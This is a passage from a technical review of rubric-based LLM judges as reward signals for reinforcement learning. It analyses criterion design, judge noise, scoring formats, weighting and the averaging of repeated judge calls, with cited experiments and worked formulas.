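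1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, and drafts criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter discards any criterion that favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o.
4. Another filter discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
5. The process stops after the filters have rejected a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments.

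In the bicarbonate rubric, step 2 might replace "discusses the risks of treatment" with "warns against correcting the acidity too fast" and "recommends new blood tests before giving more". On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The reason for removing overlap is mathematical. Treat each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. Let $\mu_k$ be how strongly criterion $k$ tends to vote for the better answer, $w_k$ its weight, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of variances and covariances of the votes' errors. If every $\mu_k$ is positive and the errors are well behaved, the chance that the weighted vote picks the worse answer is at most

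$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The fraction compares the votes' combined signal with their combined error. For one criterion with strength $\mu$ and error variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu^2/\sigma^2$. Adding a second, equally good criterion with independent errors doubles it, because the numerator becomes $4\mu^2$ and the denominator $2\sigma^2$. If the new criterion always makes the same errors as the old one, the denominator becomes $4\sigma^2$ and the fraction doesn't change.

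"Error" in this formula includes both systematic mistakes and variation between calls, so a better fraction means fewer wrong choices but not necessarily less judge noise. Shen and colleagues' benchmark results also measure only accuracy.

The method's accuracy depends on which models write its sample answers. It was highest, at 73.3%, with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell to 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, and to 60.3% with samples from GPT-4o and a small Llama model. In training, however, criteria that separate two frontier models' answers may be too hard for a small policy, so that all eight of its answers fail them. The benchmark wouldn't show this problem.

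Other methods start from known preferences. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model write criteria by contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one, and keeps only the rubrics that reproduce the known preference.

### The gap to human-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far model-written rubrics fall short. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often four of the seven judges tested chose the answer that people preferred.

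| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven judges, human rubrics beat the rubrics the judges generated themselves by 22 to 28 points. Extra computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini was slightly less accurate with 32 generated rubrics than with four.

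The generated rubrics contained many criteria, but often the wrong ones. Five generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the criteria in the human rubrics, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in those rubrics.

One prompt asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked.

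Generated rubrics improved accuracy here but reduced it in Shen and colleagues' test and for Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Holistic judges often prefer such answers, so even a mediocre rubric can help. It helps less when the judge already chooses fairly well.

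Even with rubrics written by humans, the judge chose the wrong answer at least one time in seven. Sometimes it marked an answer as failing an essential criterion but still chose it because its explanation was clearer. A program that combined the judge's verdicts on each criterion using fixed weights would have prevented that error.

The judges in this test are older than today's best models, but the October 2026 security experiment shows that a stronger model can make the same kind of mistake. Asking the model to review its own work may not help. In that experiment, three rounds of self-review left the share of correct reports that passed at 5.6%, while a single revision based on 36 reports labeled pass or fail raised it to more than 80%.

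Self-review can make even a good rubric much worse. When Opus revised the hand-written checks for four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mostly because Opus added requirements that reports give advice on fixing the problems. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a model's revisions shift a rubric towards that model's own standard for a good report.

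If experts have written some rubrics, a designer can check generated rubrics against them. *Rubricon* (2026) scores the same answers with both kinds and correlates the two rankings.

### Testing each criterion

Some faults in a criterion can be found before any judge runs. Roy and colleagues check that a criterion covers one behaviour, doesn't contradict itself, applies to a clearly defined set of cases, and describes concretely what earns a high or low score. The judge must also be able to observe the behaviour in the prompt, the answer or other material it receives. "The author understands acid–base balance" fails this test, whereas "Explains why only a partial correction comes first" passes because the judge can look for the explanation in the answer.

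Other faults appear only in the verdicts. Suppose the judge checks each of eight answers from the policy against a criterion many times, and says "yes" to answer $i$ with probability $p_i$. The judge noise is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the between-answer spread is the variance of the $p_i$. The table shows four invented cases.

| Criterion | Verdicts on eight answers | Noise | Spread | Action |
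|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions bicarbonate | Always "yes" for all eight | 0 | 0 | Drop or narrow |
| Explains the risk adequately | "Yes" half the time for all eight | 0.25 | 0 | Rewrite |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Always "yes" for three, always "no" for five | 0 | 0.27 | Keep |
| Gives far less than the full 780 mEq at first | Same verdicts as the criterion above | 0 | 0.27 | Merge |

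A criterion has no effect on a GRPO update if every answer in a group meets it or none does. If every answer meets it, the usual remedy is to narrow it until only some do, as in recursive decomposition. An exception is a check for a rare but serious failure, such as recommending a lethal dose, which has no effect in most groups but is needed when the failure occurs.

The last two criteria each pass the noise and spread tests, but together they count the dose twice. If each is worth 5 points, an answer gains or loses 10 points for one decision. Comparing the two criteria's verdicts on the same answers reveals the overlap. A larger sample may show that the criteria differ, since an answer recommending 300 mEq would meet only the last one.

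None of these tests shows whether a criterion favours good answers. "Uses at least five headings" can be observable, repeatable and different from every other item, and still have nothing to do with quality. Checking whether good answers score higher on a criterion requires some answers that experts have labelled as good or bad.

When an answer must pass every check in a rubric, Asgari and colleagues use the labels to divide responsibility among the checks. If $n$ checks fail an answer, each receives a share of $1/n$. This is the check's Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result fairly among its contributors. The share counts as credit if the answer is labeled bad and as blame if it is labeled good. If only one check fails a bad answer, removing that check would let the answer pass.

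When models revised the security rubrics, they deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only two carried any blame. They included an open-ended check for other real weaknesses, which Opus dismissed as vague. In two runs, the rubric caught every unanticipated omission at the start but only 25% and 8% of them after revision.

A rubric's overall accuracy on labelled answers can hide such faults. The original model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones, so it would be right 89% of the time on a test set where 90% of the reports were flawed. Reporting the two rates separately makes the problem obvious.

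## Scoring the criteria and combining them

After choosing the criteria, a designer must still decide how the judge scores each one and how a program turns the verdicts into a reward. The judge can give a yes-or-no answer or a rating, explain each verdict before or after giving it, and score the criteria one at a time or all in one call. These choices affect both the judge noise and the between-answer spread, sometimes in opposite directions.

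### Ten verdicts or one rating

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted yes/no criteria, and a judge grading the same answer many times marks each criterion "yes" 90% of the time. Each verdict has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten verdicts has a tenth of that variance, or a standard deviation of 0.095. The checklist is then slightly less noisy than a holistic rating from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of one point, which is 1/9, or 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1.

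Errors that occur together don't cancel in this way. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $M$ verdicts has a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}\bigl(1 + (M-1)\rho\bigr)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of one verdict. The table applies this to the ten criteria.

| Correlation between verdicts | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.04 | 0.11 |
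| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

A correlation of only 0.04 between criteria makes the checklist as noisy as the single rating. Adding criteria doesn't solve the problem, since the combined score from a hundred criteria with a correlation of 0.3 would still have a standard deviation of 0.17.

Unequal weights also reduce the benefit of averaging. *Rubric-Grounded RL* expresses this benefit as an effective number of criteria, which is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ when the errors are independent. The seven criteria for the bicarbonate question, with weights between −1 and 5, average out noise only as well as 5.4 equally weighted criteria would.

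Whether the errors are independent depends partly on how the judge works. If it grades each criterion in a separate call, random sampling in one call doesn't affect the next. If it grades them all in one call, every verdict after the first depends on text it has already written, so an early misreading can affect several verdicts. The answer's wording can cause correlated errors even with separate calls. If an answer buries its dosing advice in a long paragraph, the judge may miss it and fail the answer on every criterion about the dose. A checklist score can therefore stay steady when the judge regrades the same answer but shift when someone rewords that answer.

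Across different answers, verdicts on separate criteria are also correlated because good answers tend to meet many criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fits one quality score to each answer, and that score accounted for 73% to 85% of the information that pairs of verdicts shared. The rest may come from overlapping criteria or shared judging errors. These figures describe differences between answers, so a designer still has to measure the $\rho$ in the formula by regrading the same answers.

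The standard deviations above also measure only the noise in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A checklist with half the noise variance of a holistic rating is no improvement if its scores also vary half as much between answers.

### Yes/no verdicts or ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested three scoring choices by training policies with each. Their default judge graded every criterion in a separate call and wrote a critique before giving a yes/no verdict. They then changed one feature at a time.

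The policies were two Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on medical or science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained policies from 0 to 1 on two test sets for each subject. Two policies, two judges and four test sets gave 16 comparisons for each change. The table shows how often each change gave a higher test score than the default, and the average difference, calculated here from the published means.

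| Change from the default | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 3 of 8 (+0.004) | 7 of 8 (+0.011) |
| Critique after the verdict | 8 of 8 (+0.018) | 4 of 8, 2 ties (+0.001) |
| No critique | 4 of 8, 1 tie (+0.008) | 4 of 8 (−0.002) |
| All criteria in one call | 3 of 8 (−0.012) | 3 of 8 (−0.004) |

Ratings did better in ten of 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, because if each comparison were a fair coin toss, ratings would win at least ten 23% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, since each trained policy was evaluated on two tests. The result with GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing. The largest gain with that model was on ResearchQA, where the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589. With a weak judge, ratings had no clear advantage.

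Ratings may have helped partly because they give partial credit. Under the yes/no prompt, the judge had to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so an answer that met half of a criterion scored the same as one that ignored it. With yes/no verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers in a group had the same reward. Ratings lowered this share for every combination of policy, judge and subject.

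Zhang and colleagues suggest that this finer resolution explains the better policies, but their other results don't consistently link fewer ties to better policies. Only 3% to 8% of groups were complete ties under yes/no scoring, so using ratings to break those ties could not have helped much. Moving the critique after the verdict gave the 3B judge more ties in every setting, yet the policies improved on all eight tests. In the most extreme case, removing the critique raised the share of completely tied medical groups from 6% to 39% for one policy. That policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, almost the same as its 0.261 and 0.321 with the critique. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run, so the rates may have differed later in training.

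Ratings were also more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but this result depends on how the study measures agreement. A rating that changes from 6 to 7 between calls counts as 0.9 agreement, while a yes/no verdict that flips counts as 0. This scoring is a reasonable measure of how far the reward moves, because a one-point change in a rating moves the criterion's score by only a tenth. But it doesn't measure the SNR, because it leaves out how much scores vary between answers.

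The ratings were not consistently more accurate than yes/no verdicts. Measured against labels from three stronger models, they raised the 3B judge's accuracy in three of four settings but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's in all four. GPT-OSS-20B was also the judge whose ratings trained better policies than its yes/no verdicts did. The accuracy comparison is imperfect because the study scores ratings by their distance from the three models' average rating, but yes/no verdicts by whether they match the majority vote. Even so, an accuracy check before training GPT-OSS-20B's policies would have favoured yes/no verdicts, the format that trained worse ones.

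Whether a yes/no verdict or a rating out of 10 works better probably depends on the criterion. Suppose the criterion is "explains why only a partial correction comes first" and an answer gives half of the explanation. A yes/no judge may return "yes" on half of its calls, which has a variance of 0.25. A judge that returns 4, 5 or 6 out of 10 with equal probability has a variance of about 0.007 once its ratings are rescaled to 0–1. For "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours", the yes/no verdict may be better, since the dose is either there or not and a rating would only add variation between 9 and 10.

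Other evidence favours coarse scales. Chen and colleagues describe work by Mallinar and colleagues (2026) that replaced multi-point ratings with narrow yes/no criteria and kept only the criteria most relevant to each query. Agreement between raters improved significantly, but the two changes were made together, so the coarser scale alone may not explain the improvement. Agreement between raters also doesn't measure how consistently one judge scores the same answer. The same survey describes an experiment by another researcher named Zhang (2026) in which judges that scored the answer as a whole with detailed rubrics beat judges that checked items one by one on tasks where completeness mattered. Checking items separately can make it harder to notice that something is missing from the whole answer.

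The developers of the Salamandra language models wrote a description for every score on their scales. They switched some criteria to yes/no because even human experts struggled to tell five levels apart (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). Anyone designing a scale can test it by trying to write down what separates a 3 from a 4. If nobody can, the judge has to decide the difference itself on each call.

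*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each item on a three-level scale: 0 if it is missing or incorrect, 0.5 if partly correct, and 1 if correct. For items that a program can check, the judge only copies the relevant value from the answer, and a scoring tool decides whether it is right. This removes the judge's opinion from the verdict, but the judge can still copy the wrong value.

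The values assigned to the levels determine how much each judging error changes the score. *Thomson* uses five levels to score how well evidence supports each claim in a research report: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0.1 for no citation, 0.05 for an irrelevant citation and 0 for a contradiction. Confusing full with partial support changes a claim's score by 0.5, while confusing an irrelevant citation with a contradiction changes it by only 0.05. The boundary between full and partial support therefore most needs a precise definition.

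### Explaining the verdict

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation first, so that the verdict can draw on it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the opposite order worked better for the weak judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Giving the verdict first produced the best policy, or tied for best, on all eight tests with that judge, but on only four with GPT-OSS-20B.

They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain all the results in the table. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't influence it. Unless the judge reasons before it starts its reply, asking for a verdict and then a critique should give about the same verdicts as asking for a verdict alone. Yet policies trained with the 3B judge did better on seven of eight tests when the judge added a critique after the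 verdict, and tied on the other. The difference may come partly from the prompts, since one asked for a justification and the other for an empty field, and partly from chance.

Stronger judges did benefit from explaining themselves before giving a verdict in one benchmark, *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It contains 3,486 cases in which a judge decides whether an answer meets one criterion. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on criteria that are met and criteria that are not, so guessing scores 50%.

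| How the judge graded | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call, no explanation | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All criteria in one call, explanation first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One call per criterion, no explanation | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One call per criterion, explanation first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Having the judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict added seven to nine points. The two studies used judges of different sizes, set different tasks and measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. For a judge with only a few billion parameters, the training results are a reason to try putting the verdict first. For a larger judge, the benchmark results support putting the explanation first, though the judge then has to generate more text, and what it writes varies more at random. Zhang and colleagues found that verdicts without a critique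 were the most repeatable.

### One call or many

Grading ten criteria separately for a group of eight answers takes 80 judge calls. Grading them together takes eight, so the savings are large.

In the training experiment, the single call usually made results worse. It raised the share of tied pairs in seven of eight settings and the share of completely tied groups in all eight. The harm was greatest when the 3B judge graded science answers, where the share of completely tied groups rose from 3% to 34% for the larger policy. Accuracy and agreement between repeated calls each fell in seven of eight settings.

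The weak judge also became more lenient, answering "yes" more often at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle ones. Huynh and colleagues found a similar bias towards "yes" when they tested batched questions. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less, and policies trained on its rewards scored only 0.004 lower on average. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both policy and judge, the single call did better on two tests and worse on two.

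Pan and colleagues found that judges were seven to twelve points more accurate when they graded each criterion in a separate call than when they graded the full checklist in one call. Their benchmark probably exaggerates this gap, because it consists of criteria that are difficult to grade in a single call, with labels that come from separate calls. To build it, they had four judges grade each full checklist in one call and kept only the criteria on which those judges disagreed. Judges then explained and decided each remaining criterion separately to set the correct labels, and two further models settled the hardest cases. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them.

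Separate calls with explanations also brought different judges' scores closer together. When three judges graded the same model's answers on another benchmark, the share of criteria they considered satisfied ranged from 55% to 80% with a single call and no explanations, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and explanations. These figures compare different judges, so they don't show that any one judge became more repeatable.

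*Thomson* uses a single call for some rewards, after testing how many criteria to include per call. For instructions about length, format or structure, one call returns a verdict of satisfied, partially satisfied or violated for every requirement. Testing the batch size is a better guide than a general rule, because the harm from batching depends on the judge. A designer can grade the same answers with one, three and ten criteria per call and keep the largest batch that doesn't lower the SNR or shift the share of "yes" verdicts.

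### Who sets the weights

Gunjal and colleagues argue that a rubric needs weights because factual correctness should count for more than style. Weights can be explicit numbers, values learned from data, or labels such as "essential". Alternatively, the judge can weigh the criteria itself. One prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026) lists criteria without weights and asks the judge for a single rating from 1 to 5, with no explanation.

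Zheng and colleagues work out how much noise the judge's own weighing can add. They write the score of a travel plan for $n$ people as

$$\hat R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i + \eta_i)(u_i + \delta_i) + \epsilon$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that traveller $i$ should have and $u_i$ is how well the plan serves that person. The judge misestimates the weight by $\eta_i$ and the satisfaction by $\delta_i$, and $\epsilon$ is any error left over when it writes the final score. If the errors average zero and the different kinds are independent of one another, the variance of the score is

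$$\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2 \;+\; \operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Bigr) \;+\; \sum_i \sigma_{\eta_i}^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2 \;+\; \sigma_\epsilon^2$$

The first term comes from misjudging satisfaction, the second from changing the weights, and the third from both happening together. The same equation applies to a rubric, with criteria in place of travellers.

Suppose a plan satisfies two travellers at 9 out of 10 and two at 3, and each traveller should have a weight of 0.25. If the judge's satisfaction estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the first term is 4 × 0.25² × 1, or 0.25. If its weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the second term is 0.12 and the third is 0.01. Fixing the weights would remove 0.13 of the total variance of 0.38, about a third.

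Fixed weights can still make the score noisier than it needs to be. The first term is smallest when the weights are equal, and it grows as the weight becomes concentrated on a few people. Zheng and colleagues deliberately give more weight to travellers who are hard to satisfy, so that the policy can't ignore them. Before seeing any plan, a program calculates a difficulty $d_i$ for each traveller from that person's firm requirements, preferences and conflicts with others. The weights are

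$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. In their example, three travellers have difficulties of 5, 1 and 3, which with $\tau = 2$ gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan that satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.72 with equal weights and 0.55 with these. The calculated weights expose the poor service to the first traveller, but they also raise the first variance term by about half, assuming that the judge estimates everyone's satisfaction equally well.

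### Five ways to grade a travel plan

Zheng and colleagues compared several scoring methods on the reworded travel plans described earlier, using only the medium and good ones. Gemini-3-Flash graded the plans at temperature zero, where it always gave identical text the same score, so all the variance came from presentation.

- The holistic judge considered five aspects of the plan and then gave one score from 1 to 10.
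- With the rubric, it scored five dimensions from 1 to 10, and a program combined them with fixed weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.
- With the checklist, it answered weighted yes/no questions, including three about each traveller's firm requirements.
- With per-person scoring, it rated each traveller's satisfaction and also chose the weights.
- The last method took the same satisfaction ratings and weighted everyone equally.

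| Method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Rubric | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Per person, judge's weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Per person, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The holistic score had the lowest presentation variance with two travellers, but almost twice the rubric's variance with eight. Splitting a grade into criteria seems to help when the judge has many things to balance, and may add noise when it has few.

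Most of the improvement for large groups came from rating people separately. With eight travellers, the variance fell from 1.57 to 0.96 when the judge rated each person and chose the weights. Fixing the weights to be equal lowered it to 0.72, which accounts for 0.24 of the total drop of 0.85. For smaller groups, fixing the weights made little difference. Weights based on difficulty, with $\tau = 5$, gave a variance of 0.75 for eight travellers, only slightly higher than with equal weights.

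The checklist's variance of 2.22 shows how much correlated errors can matter. For eight travellers, the checklist had 24 questions about firm requirements, plus others with lower weights. If each of the 24 verdicts had an independent 50% chance of being "yes", the score, which runs from 1 to 10, would have a variance of 81 × 0.25/24, or 0.84, and the other questions would lower it further. Independent errors can't produce the observed variance, so many verdicts must have changed together when the wording changed. If each verdict were "yes" 90% of the time, the 24 verdicts would need a correlation of about 0.27 to produce a variance of 2.22. The study counts one scoring input for each version of a plan, which suggests that the judge answered the whole checklist in one call. That would make shared errors more likely.

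These variances leave out the spread between plans, so they don't show which method separates good plans from bad ones.

### What the travel rewards taught the policy

Zheng and colleagues then trained policies with four of these kinds of reward. Each policy started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's travel plans, and each was trained on the same 6,000 queries. The researchers tested each policy on a benchmark of 650 new tasks, with three attempts per task. Group utility measures how well a plan serves the travellers overall, and group fairness measures how evenly it serves them.

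| Reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| Holistic | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| Per-person scores, fixed weights | 7.07 | 49.82 |

The rubric was much steadier than the holistic score for large groups, but the policy trained with it was no better. Zheng and colleagues attribute the checklist's low utility to verdicts that flip when the wording changes. The rubric's result makes this explanation hard to accept, because its presentation variance for eight travellers was about a third of the checklist's, but its utility was only 0.03 higher. The three attempts per task repeat only the evaluation, not the training, so the small differences between these three policies could be due to chance.

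The per-person reward did clearly better, and it was the only one that improved fairness. Fixed weights alone do not explain this, because the rubric and the checklist had them too. The per-person reward also assessed each traveller separately, confirmed facts with travel tools, checked firm requirements with a program, and used the judge mainly for softer preferences. Any of these could have made the reward more accurate as well as steadier. Two further training runs would help separate the causes: one with the same per-person scores but weights chosen by the judge, and one with equal weights.

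According to Zheng and colleagues, the advantage grows as tasks get harder, as one would expect if unstable weights were the main problem. Their figures support this only for fairness. Compared with the holistic reward, the gain in fairness was 2.7% on easy tasks and 11.2% on hard ones, but the gain in utility shrank from 11.2% to 5.8%. The difficulty-based weights favour underserved travellers by design, so the fairness result may reflect that emphasis more than the reward's consistency.

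### When one criterion dominates the sum

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other answers in its group, so even with equal weights, a criterion on which scores vary widely affects the update more than one on which they are close.

Suppose a judge uses a rubric to rate safety and style from 1 to 7, and the two scores are added. In one group of responses, the style scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the safety scores 0.5, with no correlation between them. Style then accounts for 4/4.25, or 94%, of the variance in the total. The advantages correlate at 0.97 with style and 0.24 with safety, so the policy learns mostly about style even though the designer weighted the criteria equally.

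Ichihara and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *MO-GRPO*, a study of GRPO with several objectives. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, training disproportionately optimises the reward components with higher variance, which makes reward hacking easier. *MO-GRPO* rescales each component according to its variance before adding them, so that they all contribute evenly.

Rescaling brings back the problem of near-ties. Dividing by 0.5 gives the 0.5-point differences in safety the influence they should have if they are real, but if they are judge noise, it makes that noise count as much as the real differences in style. Measuring the noise and spread of each criterion separately shows which case applies. A criterion with little spread and a lot of noise needs clearer wording before it gets more influence.

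Standardising the total reward within each group, as GRPO does, doesn't solve this. *Thomson* points out that this step keeps datasets with high reward variance from dominating those with low variance. But it happens after the criteria have been added, so it leaves their relative influence unchanged.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the sum of points with a statistical model, similar to those used to score exams, that infers an answer's quality from its pattern of verdicts. One test ranked the same answers using random halves of a rubric and measured how well the rankings agreed. The rank correlation was 15.1 points higher with the model than with the sum on a science dataset, and 0.5 to 3.6 points higher on the others. The model therefore made the ranking depend less on which criteria the rubric included. This stability is useful, but it is separate from how much the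 judge's verdicts vary between calls.

### Geometric means and gates

A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others. In the *Thomson* rewards for reasoning, drafting and transactional work, the judge scores four to six criteria from 1 to 7. A program then takes the geometric mean of the scores (the $M$th root of the product of $M$ scores) and rescales it to between 0 and 1. The developers chose the geometric mean so that an answer that is "fluent but commercially naive" can't earn a high reward.

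The table compares two invented answers on five criteria.

| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even answer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Uneven answer | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

An arithmetic mean would give the two answers the same score, but the geometric mean scores the uneven one 0.8 points lower. This difference encourages the policy to improve its weakest area during training.

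The geometric mean also makes the reward more sensitive to noise in the lowest score. If the judge changes the uneven answer's lowest score from 1 to 2, the geometric mean rises from 4.2 to 4.8, while the arithmetic mean rises by only 0.2. Changing one of the 6s to a 7 raises the geometric mean by just 0.13. The low end of each scale therefore needs the clearest definitions, because a one-point error there changes the reward several times as much as one near the top.

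The scale has to start above zero. If yes/no verdicts were scored 0 and 1, a single "no" would make the geometric mean zero, so an answer would have to pass every check to score at all. Such a rule can reject many correct answers, as Asgari and colleagues' security reports showed.

*Thomson* uses gates for failures that no strength should offset. These are pass/fail checks that a program applies after combining the scores. For example, a response that isn't a draft of the requested document type gets a reward of zero, however well written it is. Gates keep absolute requirements out of the average, where they would either count for too little or distort the other weights.

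A gate has to be very reliable because each mistake changes the reward so much. Suppose an answer deserves 0.7 and the gate wrongly rejects it on 2% of calls. Those errors alone give the reward a standard deviation of 0.098, slightly more than all ten independent criteria in the first example combined. "Is this a contract?" may be clear enough to serve as a gate, but "Is this contract commercially sensible?" belongs among the rated criteria.

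## Averaging repeated calls and combining judges

A designer can also keep the same rubric and collect more judgments of each answer. Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces noise. Combining different judges can also reduce bias, but only if the judges make different mistakes.

### What extra calls buy

If the errors in repeated calls are independent, averaging $k$ scores divides the judge noise by $k$ but doesn't change the bias. The spread between answers also stays the same, so the SNR grows $k$-fold. In the group with an SNR of 1.27, four calls cut the noise from 1.25 to 0.31 and raise the SNR to about 5.1. The table uses the earlier formula to calculate how often an answer's advantage has the correct sign.

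| Calls per answer | SNR | Correct sign | Judge calls for eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 77% | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 82% | 16 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 87% | 32 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 90% | 64 |

Noise also averages out over answers, so the designer could spend the same money on more answers. By the earlier estimate, a judge with a given SNR needs $1 + 1/\text{SNR}$ times as many answers as a noise-free one. The total cost is then proportional to

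$$\left(1+\frac{1}{k\cdot\text{SNR}}\right)(a + kc)$$

where $a$ is the cost of generating one answer and training on it, and $c$ is the cost of one judge call. The cost is lowest at $k=\sqrt{a/(c\cdot\text{SNR})}$. With an SNR of 1.27 and a judge call that costs as much as an answer, $k$ is 0.9, so one call is best. If an answer costs ten times as much as a call, $k$ is 2.8, and three calls per answer lower the total cost by about 17%.

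Averaging does nothing for a group of equally good answers, because GRPO scales up whatever random differences remain. It doesn't reduce presentation variance either.

### One call or eight

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges use a 1-to-10 scale to score four answers to each of 1,753 RewardBench 2 prompts. They counted a prompt as correct only if the best answer had the highest average score, with no tie. Costs in the table are relative to one call per answer with GPT-5.4.

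| Judge | One call | Eight calls | Cost of eight calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with an added criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight calls cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input once when a single request returns several replies. Three calls gave about 70% of the improvement from eight. This is close to what the noise formula predicts, since three calls remove 67% of the noise and eight remove 88%.

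With eight calls instead of one, GPT-5.4's ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, which may account for most of the gain in accuracy. If every tie were between the best answer and one other, and ties were broken at random, accuracy would be 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight, a gain of about two points instead of ten. GRPO is closer to random tie-breaking, because it gives tied answers equal advantages and doesn't treat the tie as an error. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much extra calls would improve training.

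The added criterion was one sentence for each of five task types. For maths, the sentence was an instruction to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. Adding the criterion barely changed the average standard deviation of repeated scores (0.31 compared with 0.32), but it reduced ties at eight calls from 4.5% to 3.2%. The criterion seems to have helped the judge distinguish between answers without making its scores more repeatable, so its benefit added to that of averaging.

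Lowering the temperature made averaging less useful. At temperature zero, averaging eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 72.5% to 77.1%. An average of varied scores approaches the judge's expected score, but calls at temperature zero mostly return the same rounded score.

If the provider returns token probabilities, the designer can calculate an expected score from a single call. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one not. One expected score identified the successful attempt in 74.7% of pairs, about as often as the average of 16 ordinary scores. Averaging 16 expected scores raised this to 77.5%.

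Expected scores break ties, but not always correctly. In one example that Kwok and colleagues ran 100 times, the successful attempt got a higher ordinary five-point score than the failed one 12 times and tied with it 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, it scored higher 69 times and lower 31 times. If the runs are independent, averaging 16 ordinary scores would have put the successful attempt ahead about 87% of the time.

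### Spending calls where scores vary

Repeated calls sometimes return nearly the same verdicts, so averaging them removes little noise. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, three verdicts on the same criterion matched 96% of the time. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), ten gradings of the same reasoning agreed on 98.3% of rubric verdicts.

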